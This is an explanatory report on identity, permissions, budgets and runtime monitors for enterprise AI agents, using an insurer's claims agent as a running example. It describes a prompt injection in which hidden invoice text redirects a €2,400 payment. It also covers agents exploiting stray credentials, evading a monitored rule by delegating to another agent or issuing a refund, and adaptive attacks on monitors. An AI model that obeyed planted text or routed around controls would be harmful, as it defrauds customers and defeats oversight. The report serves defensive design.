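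1. **Identify the running copy.** SPIFFE is a framework for giving running programs cryptographic identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIRE checks which container the process belongs to and issues a certificate that names it as copy 14 of the claims agent. The certificate expires after, say, an hour and SPIRE renews it, so nobody has to store a password in a file.
2. **Record the user's authority.** Ines logs in. Fennick's authorization server, which issues tokens, gives the agent a token that names her as the user.
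3. **Exchange the token.** If the agent sent this token to the parts supplier, the supplier might be able to use all of Ines's permissions. The agent therefore returns to the authorization server with her token and its own proof of identity, and asks for a token that works only at the parts supplier. The standard for this step, RFC 8693, calls it token exchange. The new token names Ines as the subject and copy 14 as the actor, and it allows price queries for five van parts for the next five minutes.
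4. **Tie the token to a key.** With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the agent keeps a private key, and the authorization server writes a fingerprint of the matching public key into the token. The agent signs a short statement with each request, and the parts supplier checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature, although a thief who controls the agent can.
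5. **Cross the company boundary.** The parts supplier accepts the token only if it trusts Fennick's authorization server. The two companies therefore have to agree beforehand on keys and on what each permission means. The supplier does not need Ines's name, so Fennick can replace it with a code that only Fennick can trace.
6. **Hand on less.** The parts agent asks a warehouse agent whether the door is in stock. It first exchanges its token for one that covers a single part for one minute.

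Permissions should only narrow along this chain. Written with sets, the rule at each hand-off is

new permissions = permissions in the current token ∩ permissions of the next agent ∩ needs of the task

where ∩ keeps only what appears in all the sets. If Ines may settle claims of up to €10,000, the claims agent may enter up to €5,000 and the repair costs €2,400, then the agent's token for this case should allow one entry of €2,400.

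RFC 8693 does not guarantee this result. It leaves the choice of permissions to the authorization server's policy and allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, leaving no record of the agent. A token can list earlier agents in the chain for information, but under the standard, recipients should not base access decisions on them. Fennick should configure its own server to refuse impersonation and any request for wider permissions, and it must require the same of its suppliers by contract.

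The permissions also have to be specific enough to limit an agent to what its task requires. A traditional OAuth permission such as "write to claims" covers every claim and every amount. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets the agent request permission for a particular claim and amount. But staff cannot always predict what an agent will need, and Booth and colleagues list this among their open questions. Fennick could give an agent few permissions at the start of each task and let it request more, which works only if a person or an automated system reviews the requests.

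Narrowing an agent's permissions does not take back data it has already received. If the claims agent includes the customer's address in its price query, the parts supplier still has the address after the token expires.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that could write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to save debugging output under the name of the billing file in that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it used its own authority to carry out someone else's request.

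Agents often act for requesters who have fewer permissions than they do. Suppose partner garages can send messages to Fennick's claims agent but are allowed to see only the cases they repair. A garage asks for the file on case 7731, a car that a competitor is repairing. The claims agent can read all motor claims, so if it fetches the file with its own login, the database accepts the request and the garage receives a file it isn't allowed to see.

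With token exchange, the agent would instead present a token that names the garage as the subject. The database would check whether both the garage and the agent may read case 7731, and would refuse the request. This protection works only if the database, or a gateway in front of it, checks the subject as well as the actor, and if the agent has no broader login to fall back on. According to NIST, agents can try several routes to a goal and may exploit stray credentials they find, so an agent whose narrow request fails might use the broader login.

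Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may also work for several people in one task. If it prepares a report for three managers with different access rights, it needs three tokens and has to keep the results separate. Booth and colleagues also ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. Ines may be allowed to see each of 500 claims, but a list of all customers who have claimed for an injury should have stricter protection, which checking each request separately would not provide.

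### Published standards and drafts

Published standards already cover most of the parts in the example, but the rules for combining them across companies are still in draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of these specifications as numbered documents called RFCs.

| Specification | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **OAuth 2.0** | Limited access through tokens | Published, in wide use |
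| **RFC 8693** | Token exchange | Published in 2020 |
| **DPoP** | Ties a token to a key | Published in 2023 |
| **Rich Authorization Requests** | Detailed permissions | Published in 2023 |
| **SPIFFE** | Identities for running programs | In use, from an open-source project |
| **OAuth 2.1** | Combines OAuth 2.0 with later security rules | Draft as of February |
| **WIMSE** | Workload identity across several systems | Drafts |
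| **Transaction Tokens** | Carries the context of a request along a chain of calls | Draft |
| **Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant** | Lets one company's login system vouch for a user to another's | Draft |

The IETF's main document on agents is also a draft. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth and WIMSE to agents and where gaps remain, but proposes no new protocol. The WIMSE working group adopted the draft and by September 2026 had replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but the text is not a standard and can still change.

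NIST is at an earlier stage with agents. Its February 2026 concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the notice of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The demonstration project was still only planned at that point. The project page at NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments and invites more. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence" and replaces "AI" on the page.) A draft project description is still to come. In October, NIST also published a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

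In September, however, NIST announced that it had finished its general guidance on protecting tokens (NIST, 2026). *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidance covers how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. Fennick can apply the guidance to agents now, although it is intended for US agencies and their cloud providers.

MCP, the protocol for tools, and A2A, the protocol for handing tasks between agents, are both published and in use. MCP uses OAuth to authorise agents, and Booth and colleagues note that it follows version 2.1, which is still a draft. An A2A agent card lists login methods, but Fennick and the supplier still have to agree on whose tokens to trust and what Ines's authority permits at the other company.

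Customers' own agents are harder to identify. A policyholder's assistant may log in to Fennick's website with the policyholder's password, and Fennick might not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is working on agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as being in its early phases. NIST's own project will initially exclude external agents from untrusted sources.

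The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that current frameworks can handle simple agent scenarios and lists delegated authority among the long-term questions. In a reply to NIST, OpenID Foundation (2026) warns of a gap between what people expect of identity systems and what companies have put in place. For Fennick, the practical course is to use the published standards internally now and expect to negotiate separately with each supplier.

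### Budgets for money, tokens, calls and chip-hours

A permission determines which actions an agent may take, and a budget limits how much it may use in total. The difference matters when an agent delegates. If the claims agent may spend $10 and copies its permissions to five helper agents, each helper may also spend $10, for a total of $60. The control plane therefore has to subtract each helper's budget from the claims agent's budget.

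Fennick needs several kinds of budget because each one catches a different problem:

- **Money** covers models B and C, whose prices differ. Model A sends no bill, so Fennick has to set an internal price for it.
- **Tokens** limit long prompts and answers, including those of model A. A token limit says little about cost when an agent can switch between a cheap model and an expensive one.
- **Calls** stop an agent that repeats a failing request a thousand times, even if each attempt costs almost nothing.
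- **Chip-hours** limit training jobs. Eight X chips for six hours use 48 chip-hours, whether or not the job makes progress.

None of these restricts how much money an agent moves through its work. The claims agent may enter up to €5,000 at a time, so 100 entries could commit €500,000 while costing a few dollars in model calls. Fennick should add a daily limit on the total value of the entries.

A gateway can't calculate the price of an answer until the model has finished writing it, so to enforce a strict cap, it has to reserve the highest possible cost before sending the request. Suppose a model charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. For a request with 10,000 input tokens and a limit of 2,000 output tokens, the gateway reserves $0.03 for the input and $0.03 for the output, or $0.06 in total. If the answer has only 400 tokens, the request costs $0.036, and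 the gateway returns the remaining $0.024 to the budget. If the request times out, the gateway should keep the reservation until the bill arrives.

### A cap shared by 20 gateway copies

A single gateway can track spending by itself. Suppose Fennick runs 20 copies of its gateway to handle the traffic, and all agents together may spend $1,000 a day. Each copy admits calls worth up to $0.50 a second, and the copies combine their spending totals every 10 seconds.

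At one of these counts, the total is a cent below the cap, so every copy continues. Before the next count, they can together admit

20 copies × $0.50 a second × 10 seconds = $100

Spending can therefore exceed the cap by almost $100. Counting once a second would reduce this to $10. But if the copies lose contact with one another and keep running, the excess has no limit.

Fennick can enforce a hard cap by dividing the money in advance, much as it could divide the chip quota between Dublin and Frankfurt. A central ledger gives each copy $50, and a copy that has spent its share refuses further calls. The shares total $1,000, so the copies cannot exceed the cap even if they lose contact, provided that each one reserves the maximum cost of each call.

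The price of this method is stranded budget, money that remains unspent while agents are waiting for it. In the worst case, all the traffic goes to one copy, which stops after $50 while the other 19 hold $950. Smaller slices reduce the problem. The ledger keeps most of the money and gives a copy a new slice whenever it runs out:

| Size of a slice | Time it lasts at full speed | Requests to the ledger at full speed | Most that can be stranded |
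|---|---|---|---|
| **$50** | 100 seconds | None after the start | $950 |
| **$5** | 10 seconds | 2 a second | $95 |
| **$1** | 2 seconds | 10 a second | $19 |

With $5 slices, each copy contacts the ledger about as often as in the first design. The possible error is about the same size, but it is unspent money rather than overspending. Very small slices can block requests, because a copy with less than $0.06 left cannot admit the request in the earlier example.

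When a copy crashes, the unspent money in its slice also becomes unavailable. The ledger can't give that money to another copy until the first is known to have stopped, since a copy that has only lost its connection may still be spending. Fennick could put an expiry time on each slice, after which the copy must stop using it.

As with the chip quota, the choice depends on which mistake does more harm. For a department's internal budget, occasionally overspending by $100 may do less harm than refusing urgent claims while $95 sits unused.

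### Lending idle GPUs to research agents

Agents that train models need a budget of GPUs, but they use the GPUs irregularly. An agent may spend an hour writing code, train a model for 30 minutes and then wait for an engineer to review the result. If it held its GPUs throughout, they would be idle most of the time.

*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, November 2026) describes how LinkedIn separates the agent from the GPUs. Each agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated container on a Kubernetes cluster, with network storage for its plans, code and results. The sandbox lasts up to seven days. To run an experiment, the agent requests GPUs from a broker. The broker temporarily allocates Nvidia H100 or H200 chips that production systems are not using, within quotas that expand and shrink with production demand.

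If production needs the GPUs back, the system stops the experiment but leaves the agent running, and the agent still has its files and experiment history when GPUs become available again. An agent that needs a person's help alerts the responsible team by chat and pauses without holding any GPUs.

LinkedIn uses this arrangement for two kinds of work. One set of agents converts older models to PyTorch. It completed the conversion and full training in 92 of 115 runs, and 77 of the resulting models met the quality requirements. Teams estimated that a migration took about two weeks instead of eight. The other set searches for improvements to existing models, and found them for 28 of 100 models. These results cover the agents' work as a whole and don't show how much the lending contributed, because Ray and colleagues do not report how many GPU-hours the broker recovered or how often production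 took chips back.

Each search for improvements has a time budget and a limit on simultaneous experiments, typically four. A separate program tracks how much of the budget has been used, so an agent cannot lose count when its session ends or its context fills up. The budget is measured in elapsed hours, including time spent waiting for the slowest experiment in a round, so it does not directly limit chip-hours. Four experiments running for 48 hours use 192 GPU-hours if each has one GPU, and 1,536 if each has eight. Fennick would also need a chip-hour budget.

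The agent and its experiments also have different permissions. Training jobs can read production data through a read-only path, but the system keeps data about LinkedIn's members out of the agent's context, and deploying a model requires an engineer's approval. This division is sensible, but the agent writes the code that reads the data, so an operator has to make sure that the code cannot copy personal records into error messages that the agent receives.

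Fennick could try this on a small scale with the eight X chips it keeps free for storms. A research agent's workspace would stay on an ordinary server, and the agent would borrow the chips until claims surged.

### A valid login with a planted request

Suppose a garage's invoice contains an instruction in white text, invisible to Ines, to send the payment to a different bank account. The claims agent reads it and prepares a payment of €2,400 to that account. The payment passes every identity check, because the agent's certificate is valid, the signature matches the key, and Ines did ask the agent to settle the case. The sum is also within the agent's permissions and budget.

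*KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for controlling company agents, assumes that an authenticated agent may be under an attacker's influence, because proof of identity establishes which process is calling but not whether it can be trusted. The agent has no credentials for the system it is trying to change. A gateway holds them and acts only on a single-use grant for the exact request. However, when He and Yu tested the system with a deliberately over-permissive policy, it authorised a harmful action.

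Identity and permissions still limit the damage. The planted instruction cannot make the claims agent pay €50,000 or open the personnel files, and investigators can use the log to trace the payment to copy 14 and the invoice. To stop the €2,400 payment, Fennick has to check the payment itself, for instance by comparing the account number with the one on record for the garage.

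## Checking an agent's action before it takes effect

To stop the payment to the attacker's account, Fennick needs a component that receives every payment request before the bank does and can refuse it. Computer security has had a design for such a component since 1972.

### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Its systems had defences against outsiders, but few against an authorised user who wrote a malicious program. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of permitted uses. The monitor has to meet three conditions:

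- **It always runs.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security mechanism, and people have to protect and verify them too.
- **Nobody can tamper with it.** An attacker who can change the monitor can switch off every rule.
- **It is small enough to verify.** People have to be able to analyse and test it completely. Otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case.

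Anderson showed how the GCOS III operating system failed these conditions. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted for the user, for example to read a file. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor did not help, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. Testers had also broken into it several times.

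An agent that has read a planted instruction is in much the same position as the malicious user. According to *Tether* (2026), many companies have a second language model review an agent's commands before they run. The reviewer may catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, but it fails the third condition because nobody can test its response to every text an attacker might write. Fennick can use one to raise alarms but should leave the hard limits to fixed rules, as with its model router.

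### Four places to check an action

Fennick can place a check inside the agent, at the gateway, in the sandbox where the agent runs, or at the target, such as the claims database.

| Place | What the check can examine | Routes it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the agent** | The agent's plan and the text it has read | The agent can skip the check or rewrite it |
| **Gateway** | The tool, its inputs and the user | Direct connections, and programs that the agent starts itself |
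| **Sandbox** | Files, processes and network connections | Harmful requests over a permitted connection, and helper programs outside the sandbox |
| **Target** | The exact change and the current record | Harm that involves several systems, and logins exempt from the check |

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes voluntary from enforced compliance. Under voluntary compliance, the agent asks for a decision before it acts, but it could act without asking. Checks in the agent's own code have this weakness, especially if the agent can write and run programs. Under enforced compliance, no action can happen until the check allows it.

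A gateway can enforce compliance only if the agent has no other route to its tools. In *Mandato* (2026), tool servers accept connections only from the gateway's identity, so an agent that contacts a server directly gets no answer. But a gateway may not be able to determine what an approved command will do. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, though the script can contain any code. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that checks on tool calls do not cover what a program does after it starts, including any other programs it launches.

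A sandbox does cover those programs, because the operating system restricts everything inside it. *Tether*'s system also uses system calls to work out whether a command read, copied or uploaded a file. Most sandboxes control which resources an agent can access, but not what it uses them for. If the claims agent may connect to the payment system, the sandbox will let through a payment to the wrong account. A sandbox may also have gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes a way to force all network traffic through a gate, but programs can still exchange data through files and shared memory unless the operator closes those routes separately. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that a sandbox's protection is incomplete if the agent can call a helper tool that runs outside it.

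Nvidia's OpenShell software runs each agent in a sandbox beside a small program that intercepts the agent's attempts to open network connections (*Airlock*, 2026). The program forwards these attempts to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which applies the policy, adds the credentials and makes the connection itself. An outer barrier blocks every network path except the one to the supervisor. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) uses a similar go-between because a coarse sandbox alone would also block legitimate requests.

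For agents on its own machines, Fennick should use a sandbox that can connect only to the gateway, and keep the credentials at the gateway. It cannot sandbox an agent on a supplier's servers, so there it has to rely on the gateway and on checks in its own claims and payment systems.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Some harmful actions look harmless when a monitor checks them one at a time. Suppose the claims agent is allowed to read medical reports and to email garages because its work involves both. If it reads a customer's report and then emails a garage, the email may contain the diagnosis.

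Kaptein and colleagues write a rule for such cases as a function:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Checking an action against a rule takes four inputs: the agent and its registered details (A), the path of steps it has taken so far (P), the action it proposes (s\*), and a shared record about all agents (Σ). The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can repeat the decision later.

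Fennick's rule could give 1 if s\* is an email to an outside address and P includes reading a medical report, and 0 otherwise. An agent could then email the garage after reading only the repair estimate, but not after reading the medical report. Ordinary access control usually considers only the agent and the type of action, so it could prevent the leak only by banning all emails to outside addresses or all reading of medical reports.

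An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never email medical data", does not correspond to any such function. It makes the agent less likely to take the forbidden path, but no component stops the agent if it does. Suppose the instruction reduces leaks from one case in 100 to one in 10,000. With 10,000 cases a month, Fennick should still expect about one leak a month. An attacker can cause leaks much more often than this by finding text that makes the model ignore the instruction.

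The shared record Σ is necessary when the violation involves more than one agent. If the claims agent passes a medical summary to an agent that sells life insurance, the sales agent's own path contains no medical report. The policy engine can block the sales agent's next offer only if Σ shows where the summary came from.

For most rules, the engine can keep a few values for each task, such as the most sensitive data read so far and whether a person has given approval. It updates these values after each step, so it does not need to reread the whole path before every action.

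If several rules apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results as

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

This can block harmless actions when there are many rules. If 20 rules each give 0.05, v is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The numbers are also hard to justify, because nobody yet has enough labelled records to show that a result of 0.7 means a violation in 70% of cases. Fennick should start with rules that give only 0 or 1.

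Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments, but Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues tested such a monitor in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a file called "report.csv", which it then asks to send. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable. The monitor records which files the agent used to create each new file, so it can detect that the report contains data from the full invoices.

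At 120 points where the next action would have broken a rule, the monitor raised 107 alerts, returned "unknown" six times and missed seven violations. At 120 harmless points, it raised five false alerts and returned "unknown" twice. Of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 with its memory of those steps and 16 without it.

When the monitor also blocked actions, the number of test runs in which an agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 out of 120. The number of harmless tasks the same agent completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The tests used two small models and scripted situations. An attack strategy adapted to the monitor lowered its detection of history-dependent violations from 86% to 75%. When the monitor received incomplete records and blocked every unknown case, agents completed only 77% of harmless tasks. Fennick would face this problem with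 any supplier whose agent provides incomplete records.

*Agenra* (2026) notes that a monitor also cannot make up for a missing rule. Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not study the rules and plan around them, but they call this assumption fragile. An agent that knew the rule about medical reports could get around it by asking another agent to read the report, so the rule has to apply to the data wherever it goes, as well as to the agent.

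### Observing every step

The rule about medical reports works only if the monitor observes the agent reading the report, even though it allows that step. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) calls this mediation, where the control system is present at a step and evaluates it. Enforcement means that the system intervenes, for instance by blocking the action. A system that mediates only the steps likely to be blocked will lack the history that its rules depend on.

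In Tallam's architecture, a reasoning plane makes each decision once, using information about the agent's plan, its history and the people or agents it acts for. Four other planes, for network, identity, endpoint and data, carry out the decision with tools that companies already have, such as firewalls and login systems. The action does not go ahead if a plane that must confirm it cannot do its part.

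The reasoning plane is present at seven points: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, selects a tool, writes the tool's inputs, commits the action, and receives the result, and when the system seals the record. The commit is the last point where the system can block an action without having to undo anything. Besides allowing or denying the action, the system can pause it, escalate it to a person, modify it, defer it until a condition holds, narrow the agent's permissions, or roll back to an earlier state. For the van payment, it could restrict the agent to a single claim file at the start, then escalate to Ines when the account number does not match.

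In Tallam's design, an agent whose action is modified continues as if the changed action had been its own, so its later steps may rest on a false belief about what happened. *Kairos* (2026) instead holds back the effects of an agent's actions until the monitor has checked them, and tells the agent if one is refused. A monitor that can hold an effect and release it later can enforce more kinds of rules than one that can only allow an action or stop the agent.

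Fennick could not observe all seven points in an agent bought from a supplier. It might receive the agent's tool calls and return their results, but it could see the plan only if the supplier revealed it. Tallam argues for the architecture's properties but does not formally prove them. Tallam also tested only the decision-making component, not a full system with a live agent.

A check before an action also cannot detect problems that arise while the action is under way. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested this with simulated robots. Over 1,000 trials, their system stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and other methods that checked actions beforehand did equally well. But those methods detected none of the problems that developed during an action, while their system detected 61.3%. This limitation matters less to Fennick for an insurer's database entry,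 which takes milliseconds, than for a training job that runs for days.

### One payment through KedgeFlow

Even a correct decision can fail to control what happens next. An agent might get approval for one payment and then send another, use the same approval twice at once, or repeat a payment because the reply was lost. KedgeFlow, He and Yu's design from October 2026, addresses all three problems. Suppose Fennick used it for the van claim:

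1. **Freeze the proposal.** The agent proposes to pay €2,400 to a stated account, provided that the claim record is still at version 7. The system computes a fingerprint of these details, so any later change will show.
2. **Admit the action.** A controller checks the proposal against Fennick's rules, using evidence from sources other than the agent. One rule requires the account to match the garage's account on record, so the payment to the attacker's account fails here. A claim by the agent that someone has approved the payment does not count as evidence.
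3. **Sign a grant.** If the account is correct, the control plane signs a grant for this exact payment, with an expiry time. The grant refers to an allowance that works only once. A replacement grant would refer to the same allowance.
4. **Claim the allowance.** The agent presents the grant at a gateway, which checks the signature, the agent's identity and every detail of the request. The gateway then marks the allowance as used in a store that all gateways share.
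5. **Exchange credentials.** Through token exchange, the gateway obtains a credential that works only at the payment system. The agent never receives it.
6. **Dispatch.** The gateway checks that the grant is still valid and that the rules have not changed, then sends the request. Fennick cannot recall it after this point, even by revoking the grant.
7. **Record the outcome.** The gateway records whether the payment went through. If it cannot tell, it records "unknown". The allowance stays used in every case.

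The gateway uses up the allowance before it sends anything. A crash between these steps may leave the garage unpaid, but a restarted gateway cannot use the same allowance to pay twice.

The condition about version 7 is only as strong as the payment system's support for it. Ideally, that system checks the version and makes the payment in one indivisible operation. If the gateway instead checks the version just before it sends the request, another program could change the claim in between. Some targets support neither option, so Fennick could only check the result afterwards. He and Yu call these three levels A, B and C, and a single product can offer different levels for different actions.

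### The two guarantees and their tests

He and Yu prove two properties of this process. According to the first, at most one attempt can claim each allowance. The proof is short. A claim succeeds only if the allowance is unused, and the same operation marks it as used, so no second claim can meet the condition. This requires that:

- the steps that create, replace and claim grants all update the same lasting record, each in one indivisible operation
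- nobody restores an older copy of the record in which the allowance was still unused
- the gateway never sends a protected request without a successful claim

The second property is that every request the gateway sends is preceded by a matching grant, a successful claim and an authorisation to send, in that order. This holds even if an attacker controls the agent, provided that the components that issue grants are trustworthy and independent of the agent, that nobody can forge a signature or find two requests with the same fingerprint, that the system has correctly identified the caller, and that every route to the target passes through these checks. The last assumption is Anderson's first condition. If an administrator's old script can still log in to the payment system, for example, the guarantee does not cover payments that script makes.

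To test the first property, He and Yu had 32 or 128 clients try to claim each allowance at the same moment, with 1, 8 or 32 allowances in a test. Across 6,560 attempts on 82 allowances, exactly one attempt succeeded for each allowance, and the store refused the other 6,478. These attempts reached only the store, not a target. In a separate test of the whole path, 32 simultaneous calls with the same grant produced one change and 31 refusals. The gateway also refused requests with an altered target, altered inputs or a forged grant before using up any allowance.

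He and Yu ran all the tests on one computer, with three copies of the store. They did not test what happens if the store crashes or the network between its copies fails, although the first property depends on the record surviving such failures. They wrote a mock program to stand in for the target and used scripts to simulate the compromised agent. The tests are good evidence that the code follows the design under contention, but they don't show how it would work with a real bank or cloud provider.

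The harmful action mentioned earlier is consistent with both properties. The permissive policy allowed an agent to take a protected server out of service, the control plane issued a valid grant, and the gateway carried out exactly what the grant permitted. Similarly, if Fennick left out the rule about the garage's account, the payment to the attacker would pass all seven steps.

### When the reply is lost

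In one test, the mock target made the change and then returned an error. The error did not show whether the change had happened, so the gateway recorded "unknown" and refused the agent's second attempt. For Fennick, this would prevent a double payment, but if the first request never reached the bank, the garage would receive nothing until someone resolved the case.

As with the unanswered request for Y chips, the gateway should ask the bank about that specific attempt before anyone tries again. A €2,400 rise in the garage's balance is not enough evidence, since the money may come from another claim. Fennick can issue a new grant only after the bank confirms that the first payment did not happen and that a delayed request can no longer arrive. Some targets cannot answer such questions, so the case may stay open indefinitely. He and Yu tested this query logic only with scripted answers.

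The agent could also submit the payment again as a new proposal. That proposal would have its own allowance, so the first property would not prevent a second payment. The controller has to detect at admission that both proposals concern the same repair, for example by allowing only one open payment per invoice number.

### Two agents and three nodes

Single-use grants also do not coordinate different actions. He and Yu give the example of a service that runs on three nodes (machines in a cluster) and needs at least two of them. One agent asks to drain the first node (take it out of service), and another asks to drain the second. All three nodes are healthy, so each request is reasonable and both agents receive valid grants. If both proceed, only one node is left and the service falls below its minimum.

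KedgeFlow's checks all pass. Each agent drains the node it had permission to drain and uses its own allowance once. Checking the version of each node's record does not help either, because draining the first node does not change the second node's record.

To prevent this, the control plane has to reserve capacity when it approves the first request. The record would then show that only one node may be drained, so the second agent would have to wait. The target should also check the number of available nodes in the same operation that drains one, in case another program has removed a node without a reservation. If the first drain ends as "unknown", the control plane has to keep the reservation until someone establishes what happened. KedgeFlow does not yet have such reservations.

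The shared record Σ could hold this information, but only if all copies agree before each decision. In the implementation that Kaptein and colleagues describe, updates can take time to reach every part of the system, so two nearly simultaneous requests might both pass. Fennick must accept some waiting to enforce a strict limit, as with the chip quota in Dublin and Frankfurt.

### How many people approval would need

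A company could instead ask a person to approve every important action. Suppose each of Fennick's 40 agents proposes 30 such actions an hour, and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Reviewing all 1,200 actions would take 20 hours of work every hour, so Fennick would need 20 full-time reviewers, not counting cover for breaks or busy periods.

Faster reviews would cost less but miss more. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 decisions about agents' actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

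| Display | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short description** | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| **Description and exact inputs** | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| **Inputs, instructions and full log** | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| **The same facts, organised around the consequence** | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last display included a sentence such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from organising it could be due to chance, since the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points had a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. For violations that ran through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 with each of the last two displays. People still approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions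 with the best display.

Outside experiments, many people stop reviewing agents' actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make the action's effect clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of trust, because they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish the work. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore learn to skip checks that tired employees were already neglecting.

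### Asking people less often

Kaptein and colleagues reply that approval should be selective. A policy determines when to ask a person and what to show them, and handles the other cases itself. Figures from Hossain and colleagues allow a rough comparison. The comparison assumes that 12 of Fennick's 1,200 actions an hour break a rule and that Fennick's monitor performs as theirs did. It also assumes that Fennick's reviewers do as well as the volunteers who had the best display, but take a minute per decision.

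| Method | Reviewers needed | Violations carried out per hour | Harmless actions refused per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People review everything** | 20 | 2.9 | 168 |
| **People review alerts and unknown cases** | 1.3 | 3.4 | 10 |
| **The monitor blocks alerts, and people review unknown cases** | 0.3 | 0.8 | 52 |

The second method needs far fewer people, but they approve some violations that the monitor correctly flagged. The third prevents most of these mistakes but blocks more work. Fennick could use the third for payments and the second for actions that it can easily reverse. The real figures would differ, since reviewers who rarely see violations may approve more of them than people in a study where half the actions were violations.

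People do not necessarily become more careful when they are asked less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, seven of them outside its task. People who had to decide on every action approved 40.3% of the out-of-task actions. When a model first filtered out eight harmless actions, people approved 46.1%. A third group wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about. Not every approval was a mistake, since some of these actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, may have been welcome. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so Fennick should write "never" for any action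 it already knows it will never want, such as paying an account that is not on record.

When Fennick does ask Ines to approve a payment, the request should show her the payment, the account on record, the rule that triggered the request and whether the company can get the money back. Her approval should apply only to that exact payment, and the controller can use it as evidence at admission. But the rule that requires her approval should cover every action that sends money out of the company. Tallam describes how an agent can avoid an approval rule that names one action by reaching the same result through another. If Fennick requires approval only for the tool called "pay invoice", an agent could issue a refund to the same account instead.

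## Recording what happens and stopping agents and jobs

If an agent gets around a rule in this way, Fennick has to find out what happened and stop the agent before it does it again. Both tasks depend on records that Fennick started keeping before anything went wrong.

### Following one claim across suppliers

Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent's work as a path of steps, each with a type (such as a model call, a tool call or a hand-off to another agent), an input and an output. In the van case, the logs of Fennick's gateway, model A, the parts supplier and the bank each hold some of these steps, among thousands of entries for other claims.

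A trace identifier links the logs of different programs. The first program creates a long random number, and every later program copies it into its own log and passes it on. Each step, called a span, also records its own number and that of the step that caused it, so software can arrange the steps as a tree. The traceparent web standard defines how to send these numbers with a request. Docker's *OpenTelemetry Tracing* describes an agent program that uses traceparent to join model calls, tool calls, hand-offs and switches between suppliers in a single tree.

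Fennick's entry for the van payment might contain these invented values:

| Field | Value | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace** | Trace 7f3a, step 14, caused by step 12 | What led to the payment |
| **Identities** | Ines; claims agent 3.2, copy 14 | Who asked for it and which process made it |
| **Model version** | Model A, 2 November | Whether a faulty version was involved |
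| **Policy version** | Payment rules, version 31 | Which rules applied at the time |
| **Decision** | Allowed under rule 8, at 14:06:21 | Why the payment went ahead |
| **Outcome** | Confirmed by the bank, at 14:06:23 | Whether the money moved |
| **Cost** | 6,200 tokens, $0.02 at the internal price | Which budget paid for the work |

Without the policy version, an auditor in March might judge a November payment by rules that Fennick wrote in January. The gateway should record the decision before it sends the payment. If the gateway then crashes, staff can see that the decision has no recorded outcome and ask the bank whether the payment went through.

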